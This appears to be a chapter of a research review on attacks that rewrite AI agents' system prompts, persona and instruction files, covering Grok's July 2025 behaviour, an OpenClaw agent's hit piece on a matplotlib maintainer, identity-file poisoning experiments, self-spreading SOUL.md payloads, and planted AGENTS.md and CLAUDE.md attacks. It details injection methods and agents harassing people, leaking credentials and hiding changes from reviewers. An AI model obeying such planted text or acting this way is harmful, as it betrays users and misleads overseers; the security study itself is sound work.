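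xAI explained the next day that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025), whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI did not name them. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* suspected Musk, who had shared a post about murdered white farmers the day before, but acknowledged that it had no proof. xAI restored the earlier prompt, promised stricter review and began publishing Grok's prompts.

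The edit seems to have influenced Grok's choice of topic more than its conclusions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) quotes Grok's reply to a question about a baseball pitcher's pay. The reply didn't mention baseball, but noted that South African courts and officials had called the genocide narrative "imagined". The edit probably affected answers to unrelated questions because a system prompt accompanies every request. Unless the added text limited when it applied, the model had to infer that the text didn't apply to a question about baseball.

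The altered prompt may also have affected Grok's answers about the Holocaust. On 15 May, Grok questioned the figure of six million Jews killed and attributed it to "mainstream" sources. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the prompt reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of mainstream narratives in general. That wording comes from Grok's own description of its prompt, which could be wrong, and xAI did not confirm a connection.

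An earlier edit, in February 2025, told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. It was less conspicuous because it affected only one kind of question, and users discovered it by asking Grok to show its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, said an employee had made the change because they thought it would help, and xAI had since reversed it. The Decoder reports that Grok's answers on the subject were still milder in April, which suggests that xAI had other ways of steering it.

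Of these changes, the May edit comes closest to a role-setting attack by an insider. Somebody evaded the company's controls, and the edit changed Grok's answers to people who had asked about something else. Their motive is unknown, and they may not have intended Grok to raise the subject everywhere.

### July 2025: 16 hours of old instructions

Grok's behaviour was much worse in July, but nobody has reported an unauthorised edit from that month. The table combines xAI's account, reported in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), with the prompt changes that journalists noticed. Times are Pacific.

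| Date in July 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has improved Grok "significantly" |
| 6 July | xAI adds public instructions to assume media bias and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that are well substantiated |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. | A software update accidentally restores a set of old instructions |
| 8 July, about 3 p.m. | xAI suspends Grok's replies, 16 hours after the update |
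| 8 July | xAI removes the public "politically incorrect" line |
| 9 July | Musk says that Grok was too compliant with users; xAI launches Grok 4 |
| 11 July | xAI apologises and names the instructions it holds responsible |
| 15 July | xAI restores the public line |

During those 16 hours, a user asked which 20th-century figure would best deal with "anti-white hate", and Grok named Adolf Hitler. When another user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok recommended rounding people up and putting them in camps. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character. According to Maginative (2025), Turkey blocked some of Grok's content after it insulted President Erdoğan, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission over remarks about Polish politicians.

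xAI looked for the cause by running ablations, in which researchers remove parts of a system and check how its behaviour changes. It identified three "operative lines", which Willison (2025) reproduces. One described Grok as telling it like it is and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." The last told Grok to "reply to the post just like a human", keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the original post.

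### How these lines could produce hate speech

xAI's explanation is most specific for the line about tone. It said that this line made Grok put agreement with earlier posts in a thread ahead of responding responsibly or refusing. In a thread of antisemitic remarks, a reply that reflects the tone will be antisemitic too. That reply then joins the thread and influences the next one, so hostility can build up from a single post by a troll.

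Quoted text normally has no authority under the instruction hierarchy, but Grok's restored prompt let strangers set the manner of its replies through their posts, without needing access to the prompt.

The line about political correctness made offence acceptable and suggested whom to offend. Marks and colleagues propose that a role prompt selects one of the many characters a model has learned. If so, the line may also have led Grok to express the opinions of someone who talks about themselves this way. Nobody outside xAI appears to have tested this explanation.

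Few people post refusals or flat corrections in a heated argument, so an instruction to sound human and engaging discourages a model from writing them. xAI said that the instructions sometimes led Grok to ignore its "core values" to make a reply engaging. The rule against repeating information may have made this worse, since one way to add something new to a hateful thread is to be more hateful than the last post, but this is speculation.

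xAI attributed most of these effects to the three lines together. It gave no success rates, and it did not explain whether any line was enough by itself or how many posts it had tested. Its results therefore identify plausible causes without measuring them.

Some independent evidence suggests that Grok copies users' tone. In *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automatic classifier flagged 366 of Grok's replies (0.09%) as toxic. Three people reviewed the flagged replies and found that they clustered around two situations: users had asked Grok to play a character, or users had sworn at Grok and it had replied in the same style.

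At least one of the flagged replies dates from March, so the 7 July update can't have caused it. But the restored instructions were old, and xAI did not publish its prompts until May, so outsiders can't tell whether the same line was already in use in March.

The dataset is unreliable evidence about the worst posts. It covers 8 July, yet the classifier found no threats or attacks on people's identity in it. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have removed the most serious failures before they collected the data, and their sampling or classifier could have missed others.

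### Competing explanations for July

On 9 July, Musk said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. That explanation fits the question about historical figures, which invited an extreme answer, better than it fits other posts. In an exchange that Maginative describes, a user only asked Grok to identify a person in a screenshot, and Grok added an antisemitic comment about her surname. If Grok was too compliant here, it was complying with xAI's instructions more than with the user's.

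Many journalists blamed the public instructions of 6 July instead. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced the behaviour to the line about politically incorrect claims. Fortune (2025) had already reported an apparent shift to the right after the public change, which it dated to 7 July. The Verge Today reports that the restored instructions were a separate set, which included telling Grok to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetically opinionated. Some coverage treated the two sets as one. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, for example, lists the politically incorrect line among the restored instructions.

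The timing supports xAI's account, because the public line had been in force for about a day before the update and the posts came after the update. xAI also restored the line a week later, which suggests that it did not think the line was enough to cause the posts on its own. But both sets of instructions were active on 8 July and encouraged the same kind of behaviour, so they may have had a stronger effect together than either would have had alone. To test this, xAI would have to run Grok with each set alone and with both together, and it has not reported doing so.

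The line's later history doesn't settle the matter either. *Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a Grok 4 system prompt that still contains the line, but the model is different and the prompt has a new safeguard, which tells the model to reject any vulgar earlier replies by Grok that it comes across.

Musk offered another explanation on 12 July. He wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in at the level of the foundation model, the underlying model that the prompt steers. Training does limit what a prompt can bring out. But Musk's explanation shows why Grok could write such posts better than it shows why so many appeared on one day, unless xAI also changed the model that night.

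New York Times reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through its programming interface, using system prompts from different dates, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. One question asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics when given the May prompt, but named the left when given the 6 July prompt. A business version of Grok that runs without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

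The prompts controlled Grok's political slant only imprecisely. According to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025), by 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, but about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues. The Times measured political slant, not hate speech, so its test cannot show which prompt lines caused the posts of 8 July.

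The July Grok episode is best treated as a natural experiment, in which researchers observe the effects of a change they did not arrange. Its strength is that it involved real users, trolls and consequences, but no second Grok ran without the restored instructions on the same day for comparison. It is also unclear which change ended the episode, because xAI suspended replies, removed both sets of instructions and added a hate-speech filter at nearly the same time. The company holds the logs and the exact model, so outsiders have to take its ablations largely on trust.

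The posts also affected Grok after xAI removed the instructions. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web, found the jokes about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its name. Willison reports that xAI then added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of earlier versions. An agent's posts under one role setting can therefore influence its identity under the next.

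At least one harmful Grok persona was deliberate. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a conspiracy-theorist character whose prompt included an instruction to convince users that a secret cabal controls the world.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, the personal-assistant software that uses a file called SOUL.md to define an agent's identity. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the proposal because the project requires that a human understand any new code.

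The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting a "little fiefdom". Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised but left the post online.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and described the project as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs, manage its own schedule and blog frequently. When the agent reported comments from maintainers, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published, and recalled only telling the agent to "act more professional" after criticism arrived. The agent kept running for six days after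 the post.

Shambaugh published the SOUL.md file that the operator gave him. It calls the agent a "scientific programming God" and tells it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and push back against humans or AIs who try to intimidate it. It contains no order to harm anyone and none of the usual features of a jailbreak. One rule tells the agent not to be "an asshole" or leak private information, but says everything else is "fair game".

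Shambaugh considers it 75% likely that the agent wrote the post without direction, 20% likely that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% likely that a human wrote it while posing as an agent. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. It worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and the post attacking him appeared eight hours in. It also produced long posts faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence that software was operating the account, but weaker evidence that nobody had told it what to write, because the operator could have sent it a message at any point.

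The operator's account also has gaps. One clause in the published text reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the surrounding denials suggest a missing "not". Nobody has published the operator's messages or the agent's full logs, and the SOUL.md file could be incomplete or invented. Gizmodo's *It's Probably a Bit Much to Say This AI Agent Cyberbullied* argued that people alarmed by the incident were too credulous.

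### How far the persona explains the attack

If the file is genuine, it fits the post well, since an agent told not to stand down would be more likely to treat a routine rejection as a fight. But the persona was only one part of the set-up. The instruction to blog gave the agent a place to publish, and the operator habitually told it to respond by itself, so no human was in a position to stop it. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so it is unclear which one wrote the post or whether another would have done so with the same file.

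Who wrote the persona is also uncertain. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md invites the agent to revise the file as it learns. In a passage quoted on Hacker News, the operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared, but assumed the file had changed after the agent joined Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. If so, the agent helped write the persona that later shaped its behaviour, without any attacker's involvement.

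Later research has tended to leave out these doubts. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) calls the incident a real-world warning sign and describes the agent as autonomous. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (Wilson, Dang et al., 2026) cites it as a documented case of personality drift, although Shambaugh treats drift as only one possibility.

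Wilson and colleagues, however, ran the kind of comparison that the incident lacks. They put OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in SOUL.md. Of these, the default agent used 10.8 phrases signaling disagreement per 100 sentences, and one with a contrarian persona used 32.7. Four agents with the default persona on other models used between 13.6 and 20.2, which suggests that the persona made more difference than the choice of model.

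This supports the idea that a combative SOUL.md makes an agent more argumentative, but it is much weaker evidence that such a file leads to a personal attack. The count included mild words such as "but" and "however", and each persona had only one agent. The comparison with other models is also uneven, because the researchers reminded the five agents to follow SOUL.md at the start of every session but did not remind the agents on other models. They also stopped the agents from editing their SOUL.md files, to prevent the drift that may have occurred in the matplotlib case.

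## Rewriting a personal assistant's identity files: experiments on OpenClaw

The operator in the matplotlib case could not say who had written parts of the agent's persona, because OpenClaw agents can edit the files that define them. An attacker can exploit this by getting the agent to make an edit, without breaking into the owner's computer, and the new text will still be there in the next session. Researchers have measured how often such edits lead to harm, and how much more influence text has in SOUL.md than in an ordinary file.

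### The files and who edits them

OpenClaw keeps an agent's standing text in a folder called the workspace. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* lists what each file is for.

| File | What it holds |
|---|---|
| SOUL.md | Persona, tone and boundaries |
| IDENTITY.md | The agent's name, general manner and emoji |
| USER.md | The owner's preferences, relationships and current projects |
| AGENTS.md | Operating rules, including how to use memory |
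| MEMORY.md | Lasting facts and decisions |
| skills/ | Add-on abilities, which can include programs |

According to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, the software normally adds the first five files to the system prompt on every turn. A sentence in USER.md therefore has more authority than one in CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code delivers as a user message. AGENTS.md has the widest reach, because the helper agents that OpenClaw starts for subtasks receive it but not SOUL.md or USER.md. In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that OpenClaw loaded these files without checking for tampering, and that a changed AGENTS.md survived restarts.

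OpenClaw's templates have encouraged agents to edit some of their identity files themselves. Under the default persona in the *SOUL.md template*, the agent starts each session afresh and should update its files because they are its memory. It is supposed to tell the user about any change to SOUL.md, but the template doesn't require it to get permission first. Under a May 2026 version of the *USER template*, the agent was also supposed to learn about its owner and update the file as it went.

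This makes the assistant more useful, since the owner doesn't have to repeat his preferences. But the agent then has to distinguish a real preference from one an attacker invented, even though both are ordinary sentences.

### Poisoning a working assistant

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, ran OpenClaw on a Mac Mini and connected it to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the computer's file system. In one session, they used a prompt to get the agent to add a false entry to one of its files. In a later session, they sent a prompt requesting something that would cause harm if the agent relied on that entry. The agent no longer had the first conversation, so the attack could only work through the file.

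The researchers chose 12 harms. Six were leaks of private information: the keys that programs use to log in to services, customers' payment records, the owner's location, a passport scan, confidential work emails and psychiatric notes. The other six were hard to undo. The agent could cancel a business's subscriptions, refund its recent payments, permanently delete emails or delete its own workspace. It could also send an email in the owner's name that ended a contract or gave the attacker control of a cloud account.

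Security researchers wrote 88 test cases by hand: 12 without poisoning, 24 with false facts in the agent's memory or conversation, 26 with poisoned identity files and 26 with malicious skills. The researchers ran every case five times on each model. An attack succeeded if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation, so refusals and clarifying questions both counted as successful defences. The researchers checked the outcome outside the agent, for example by seeing whether an email had arrived. They owned all the accounts and used Stripe's test mode, so no money moved.

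| Model | Harmful action without poisoning | Harmful action with poisoned identity files |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.7% | 85.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.7% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 25.0% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.0% | 33.1% |

Harmful actions became much more common on all four models. The exact size of each rise is less certain because the 60 unpoisoned trials per model were repeats of only 12 cases, and the 130 identity trials were repeats of 26. The 26 cases also cannot be spread evenly over 12 harms, so some harms count for more in the second column than in the first. The uncertainty matters most for Opus, where a few cases could account for much of the difference.

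Wang and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the agent's architecture rather than in any particular model. The rise on every model supports this, but the choice of model still matters a lot. Under the same attacks, Sonnet 4.5 took the harmful action more than two and a half times as often as Opus 4.6.

### From a false backup address to leaked credentials

In one attack, the first prompt gets the agent to record the attacker's web address in USER.md as the owner's backup location. In a later session, the agent receives a request to copy its login keys to "my backup location". It looks up the address in USER.md and uploads the keys without asking.

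An honest owner could send the second request, but the agent refused it when USER.md did not contain the false address. According to Wang and colleagues, the poisoned agent still treats uploading credentials as sensitive, but it also treats the destination as approved by the owner. The attacker has changed only one fact that the agent uses to decide what its owner wants, without making the agent less cautious or more malicious.

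The unpoisoned agent's refusal is hard to interpret because it has no backup address on file. It may only have asked where to send the keys, and the researchers count a request for missing information as a defence. Some of the difference between the two columns may therefore come from the missing address rather than better judgement.

A false backup address is harder to detect than some other poisoned entries because no outside record shows where an owner prefers to keep his backups. In another attack, the researchers planted a false memory that the owner regularly issued batches of refunds, which someone could check against Stripe's records. The owner would probably notice the strange address, but only if he opened the file.

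The experiment does not show how an outsider would get the first prompt to the agent. The researchers sent their prompts through Telegram, a messaging service that owners use to talk to OpenClaw, and they say they study what happens after an injection succeeds. Instructions in a web page or a stranger's email would carry less authority, so they might be less likely to get the agent to make the same edit.

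### Accepting the edit and acting on it

Wang and colleagues also measured the two phases separately. The table shows the results for identity files, including the product of the two phases' rates and the rate measured for the whole attack.

| Model | Accepted the edit | Took the harmful action once the file was poisoned | Product | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.2% | 93.1% | 83.0% | 85.4% |
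| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.4% | 91.5% | 78.1% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 96.2% | 76.2% | 73.3% | 63.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 65.4% | 60.8% | 39.8% | 33.1% |

For Sonnet, the product is 0.892 × 0.931 ≈ 0.83, close to the measured 85.4%. For GPT-5.4, the product is ten points higher than the measured rate. The product and the measured rate can differ because the researchers measured the second phase in separate runs, in which they put the poisoned text into the file themselves. When the agent makes the edit, it may choose weaker wording or add a caution.

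Averaging can also make the product of the two phase rates differ from the overall success rate. Suppose there were only two cases. In the first, the agent always accepts the edit but takes the harmful action half the time. In the second, it accepts the edit half the time but then always takes the action. Each phase averages 75%, so the product is about 56%, but each attack succeeds half the time. GPT-5.4's lower overall rate would make sense if it readily accepted edits that it later didn't act on.

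The total can also exceed the product because an agent sometimes takes the harmful action even when the edit fails. Sonnet rejected 10.8% of the edits. If it took the harmful action in those cases at its unpoisoned rate of 26.7%, the estimate would rise by about three percentage points to 85.9%. The same correction would widen the gap for the other three models, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Chance variation between runs also contributes.

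Models resisted in different phases of the attack. GPT-5.4 accepted more identity edits than any other model but was more likely than Sonnet or Gemini to stop before the harmful action. Opus resisted more in both phases. The researchers report that some models were especially reluctant to change AGENTS.md, which contains the agent's rules of behaviour.

### Character and trust

Wang and colleagues' identity category covers SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, USER.md and AGENTS.md, so it includes the agent's character, its operating rules and the people and places it trusts. The false backup address changes whom the agent trusts but not its persona. The playful personas that Zhang and colleagues evolved, by contrast, altered the model's manner and contained no false information about the user.

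The study reports one success rate per model for all 26 identity cases, without breaking it down by file or kind of change. The 85.4% for Sonnet therefore doesn't measure how often giving an agent a malicious personality succeeds. The researchers describe identity poisoning mainly as a change in whom the agent trusts, which suggests that many cases used false contacts and addresses, but they do not say how many.

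Averaged over the four models, attacks through identity files succeeded 64.3% of the time, compared with 68.3% through skills and 74.4% through false facts. Many of the skill attacks did not depend on the role setting, because the agent ran a program without reading the hidden commands in it.

The tests with false facts give some evidence that text in a persistent file influences an agent more than text in the conversation. Opus took the harmful action 80% of the time when a false fact was in MEMORY.md, compared with 40% when it appeared only earlier in the same conversation. The rate was also higher with the file for Sonnet (98.3% against 80.0%) and Gemini (100% against 76.7%), but almost the same for GPT-5.4 (85.0% against 83.3%).

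### Later changes to OpenClaw

OpenClaw has since restricted who can write to some of these files. Its *Memory architecture* lists AGENTS.md and other instruction files as written only by humans. A background process now compiles MEMORY.md and USER.md from the agent's notes, excluding material from web pages and other untrusted sources. The software stores each memory's source separately from its text, so a memory isn't trusted more because its text claims to come from the owner.

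These changes should make it harder for a web page to plant a false backup address. They may do less against the method in the experiment, because the agent can still change USER.md when the user directly asks, and the researchers sent their prompts through a channel that an owner would use. A false entry that got in might also influence the agent more than before, because OpenClaw's *User model* describes the contents of USER.md as directives for future sessions. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier version, so their success rates may not apply to the current one.

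The status of SOUL.md is less clear because its default text still describes the file as "yours to evolve", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that only humans write instruction files.

### Text in SOUL.md and text elsewhere

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about the persona file itself. The paper studies instructions that get an agent to adopt an idea or perform an action and then persuade other agents to do the same. It mainly examines how such instructions spread through groups, but each step of that spread depends on how a single agent treats text in its own files.

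They built a simplified imitation of OpenClaw. Each agent had its own isolated computer environment, an empty MEMORY.md and a SOUL.md that the software inserted into the system prompt. Two agents could exchange messages for ten turns each. The software then wiped the conversation, and an agent began its next session with only its files. An LLM judged whether an agent's files now contained the instructions and would probably lead it to pass them on.

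The researchers tested four actions. One payload (the text carrying the instructions) got the agent to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency. Another got it to secretly alter git, a program that tracks changes to code, so that git added a label to the user's files. The third got it to delete files from the user's home folder, and the fourth got it to run an installation script from an unknown source. An LLM repeatedly rewrote the most successful payloads to find effective wording, usually for up to 14 rounds. Most tests used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash.

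The researchers put the payload in the first agent's SOUL.md with no other text. Later agents chose where to save it, and 88% of those infected used SOUL.md. The table shows what happened when a new agent was exposed to each kind of carrier.

| Where the carrier kept the payload | New agent infected | Carrier failed to spread it | New agent did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md, with no other text (first agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
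| SOUL.md (later agents) | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Other files | 17% | 68% | 14% |

For a single agent, the most informative figure is how often a carrier tried to spread the payload, because it shows whether the agent acted on its own files. Among the later agents, those with the payload in SOUL.md did so in about 77% of meetings, compared with about 32% for those that had saved it elsewhere. Papadopoulos and colleagues explain that agents often overlooked or dismissed the instructions when they were not in the system prompt.

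This comparison probably overstates how much the choice of file matters. An agent that saved the payload in an ordinary file may already have been less inclined to follow it, or may have written a weaker version. Isolating the effect of location would require putting identical text in different files. The figures also measure whether the agent spread the instructions, not whether it caused damage.

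The first agent almost always spread the payload, while later agents that kept it in SOUL.md failed to spread it in nearly a quarter of meetings. Later agents usually had OpenClaw's default persona in the same file, and the payload sometimes merged with it. An attacker who replaces the whole persona may therefore gain more control than one who adds a paragraph, although the replacement would be easier to notice.

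### What survives when the conversation is wiped

After a small drop at the second agent, the four payloads infected new agents at a roughly constant rate, even though the software wiped the conversation between sessions. They lasted because they included instructions for each agent to copy them word for word. In one published transcript, an agent starts a session, reads SOUL.md and finds the cryptocurrency file. It has no memory of the conversation in which it accepted the text, so it concludes that it chose to keep both. It then offers the instructions to the next agent as a tradition worth continuing.

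Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried to spread ideologies, such as concern for whales or the dominance of a particular country, but these were less stable. Some passed through ten agents nearly intact, but many changed as agents reworded them. One payload about American dominance became a note about the agents' dependence on ordinary processors and Linux. A specific instruction with exact wording therefore seems more reliable than a broad change of values for an attacker who wants a lasting effect.

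### Empty and detailed personas

The researchers also varied the SOUL.md of the agent receiving the payload. Agents were more susceptible when the file contained only a statement that their soul was not yet defined than when it contained OpenClaw's default persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted the payloads well with the default persona but began to follow them when the file was empty.

Giving an agent a detailed character did not reliably protect it. The researchers tried five characters, including a pirate and a Zen master. In one transcript, the pirate installs the unknown program and saves the instructions while still talking like a pirate. The default text helps more, possibly because it tells the agent to respect the user's data and check before taking public actions, whereas a pirate persona mostly changes how the agent talks. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the default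 text stopped the four payloads.

Agents with coding tasks also spread the payloads less, but mainly because infected agents returned to their projects and didn't mention the instructions to anyone. The text stays in the persona file, so a busy agent can be infected and show no sign of it.

### Why models differed

No payload worked on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even when the researchers put one directly into its SOUL.md, the model refused to follow the instructions, deleted them and warned the other agent. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Haiku 4.5, although the researchers had developed the payloads mainly against Haiku. A model's general ability was therefore a poor predictor of its resistance.

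Sonnet 4.6's immunity seems to come from a general tendency to reject instructions that copy themselves. It rejected them even when the action was harmless, and further rounds of rewriting did not change this. A false backup address contains no such instruction, so the result does not show that Sonnet 4.6 would resist the attack that worked so well on Sonnet 4.5. Neither study tested Sonnet 4.6 on a poisoned USER.md.

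### Weaker results for harmful content

Openly harmful payloads spread less well. In the chains of agents, Haiku 4.5 never passed on the ideologies that the researchers considered harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over humans, but Gemini 3 Flash sometimes did. Several attempts to develop a payload that steals secrets failed completely on Haiku, while such a payload had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

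Haiku accepted harmful actions when the payload made them look useful. The file-deletion payload, for example, described the files as rubbish left by the computer's previous user. The usual search found no wording that worked on Haiku for this action, so the researchers had Claude Code read the transcripts and revise the text until it worked. Some agents that accepted the installation payload inspected the script before running it, so they did not follow the instructions exactly. The models' training seems to have protected them when they could recognise the harm, as with many of the openly harmful requests in earlier experiments.

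Papadopoulos and colleagues call the threat real but currently limited. Their agents had little other text in their context and could freely edit part of their own system prompt, which is not true of every product. The payloads may be weaker than those a skilled attacker could write, because the search did not use known jailbreaks.

The researchers then looked for similar attempts in about 700,000 Moltbook posts made up to mid-March 2026. They found roughly 2,000 posts, by about 400 accounts, that tried to get agents to spread something. One campaign, for a mock religion called Crustafarianism, promoted an installation command that overwrote an agent's SOUL.md and memory with the religion's text. The main promoter wrote most of the campaign's posts, and other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command. It is unclear from the posts how many agents ran it.

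## Instruction files in real attacks with coding agents

Attackers have used hostile instructions in real attacks, both to hijack other people's coding agents and to configure their own. Most published accounts come from security vendors, which often have evidence that nobody else has, but alarming cases also help them sell their products. Some of their reports mix an attack they found with one they staged.

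### A hostile prompt in an official update

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious code into version 1.84.0 of the official Amazon Q Developer extension, which adds an AI coding assistant to the code editor Visual Studio Code. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the system that builds the extension held an access token with broader permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to add the code to the extension's public source files, and the build system automatically included it in the release.

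The attacker planned to cause harm through the agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), a vulnerability record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes code that ran when the Amazon Q extension for VS Code started and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line agent. The attacker aimed to delete the user's files and cloud resources, according to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025).

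A syntax error stopped the call, and AWS reports that the code changed nothing in its customers' systems. The attacker did ship hostile instructions in a trusted update, but the incident doesn't show whether the agent would have obeyed them. BeyondMachines reports that the attacker contacted 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater", so publicity may have been the main motive.

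This is a borderline case of a role-setting attack, because the code would have given the agent a task without changing its standing guidance. But an attacker can use the same route to change a role setting. Guo and Cai list third-party software that comes with a back door as one way to poison a system prompt, and here the back door came in the maker's own update.

### An AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder

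The clearest case of a planted instruction file comes from Forever Security, a company whose software monitors coding agents. In October 2026, it reported finding a hostile AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to install function-color, a malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* reports that Forever's software blocked the attempt. The package was part of a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years, and npm has since removed the package.

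A website can save a text file such as AGENTS.md to the Downloads folder without a click or the user's permission. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but they don't check text files this way. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in a folder it does not trust, but it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. If the user later starts Codex in that folder and gives it any task, Codex treats the attacker's file as standing guidance.

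The planted file looks like ordinary engineering guidelines and is 13 KB long, well within the 32 KiB of instruction files that Codex accepts by default. Forever's researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, found that Codex refused a short request to install the package, so the file's length and dull tone seem to help the attack. PackHallu's search, by contrast, produced urgent announcements of a mandatory change.

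Nobody knows how the file got onto the computer. Weizman and Samet assume that a browser downloaded it from a compromised website, according to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*. That explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, and the real-world evidence consists of one file on one computer.

Weizman and Samet then tested the file on Codex. They also wrote their own CLAUDE.md for Claude Code to see whether the problem extended to another product.

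| | AGENTS.md for Codex | CLAUDE.md for Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Author | An unknown attacker | Forever's researchers |
| Found outside tests | Yes, on one computer | No |
| What the agent does | Changes its own settings, then installs a package | Saves a setting that sends its traffic to the attacker's server |
| Success in tests | More than 90% | About 50% |
| Lasting effect | Every later Codex session on the computer runs the attacker's command | The attacker's server can control Claude Code the next time it starts in that folder |

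These percentages can't be used to compare the two agents' safety, because the files had different wording and aims. Weizman and Samet did find Claude Code much harder to fool, and needed a quite different attack to succeed. Neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar gives the number of attempts. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated virtual machine.

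The press coverage also confuses what Forever found with what it built. TechRadar says the planted file steals login tokens as well as installing malware, but Help Net Security attributes the token theft to the researchers' own CLAUDE.md. There is therefore no evidence here of a real attack on Claude Code.

### Redirecting the agent's traffic

Claude Code runs on the user's computer but sends its requests to a model on Anthropic's servers. The researchers' CLAUDE.md file described the attacker's server as a company's internal gateway and contained instructions to send requests there instead. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change to where it sends requests, and it often refuses changes that look wrong.

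Each request carries a token that keeps the user logged in. Weizman and Samet replayed a captured token and took over the account without running any code on the victim's computer. The attacker's server could also pose as the model the next time Claude Code started in that folder, and tell it to run commands without the sandbox that limits what they can reach. In about a fifth of the tests, the researchers' file got Claude Code to start a helper agent that connected through the attacker's server at once, so they did not have to wait for a new session.

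The attacker needs the real model to comply only in the first step. After that, the attacker's server supplies the replies, so the model's training no longer protects the user.

Researchers at the security company Check Point had earlier reached a similar result without persuading the model. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes a flaw, since patched, that let a project's settings file redirect Claude Code's traffic before the user was asked whether to trust the project. Weizman and Samet argue that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch in the Downloads attack, since an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as designed. They compare the agent to a browser that displays a phishing page. The comparison fits the model's behavior, but the makers still decide which folders an agent trusts and which settings it can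 change.

In Forever's data, the conditions for the attack appear to be common among its customers. About half of them run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and about a quarter of agent sessions open a browser, so an agent could itself visit the page that plants the file. Companies that pay to have their agents monitored probably use them more than most, so the figures may not apply to other users.

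### A software library that writes the file

A hostile AGENTS.md can also come from inside a project. In 2025, security researchers at NVIDIA wrote a harmful software library and added it to a small program. When Codex built the program, the library ran and created a new AGENTS.md, which Codex then followed.

The user had asked Codex to change the program's greeting from "Hello, World!" to "Hello OpenAI". The planted file contained instructions to add a five-minute pause instead, leave out the requested change, and describe the work as if it had done what the user asked. The resulting program has the pause and the old greeting. Codex also added a comment with instructions for AI summarisers not to mention the pause, and the automatic summary of the proposed change did not mention it.

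NVIDIA reported this attack to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added beyond an ordinary compromised library, and whether reviewers would see the change in the code. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not significantly raise the risk and planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this assessment fair, because an attacker who controls a library can already run code on the machine.

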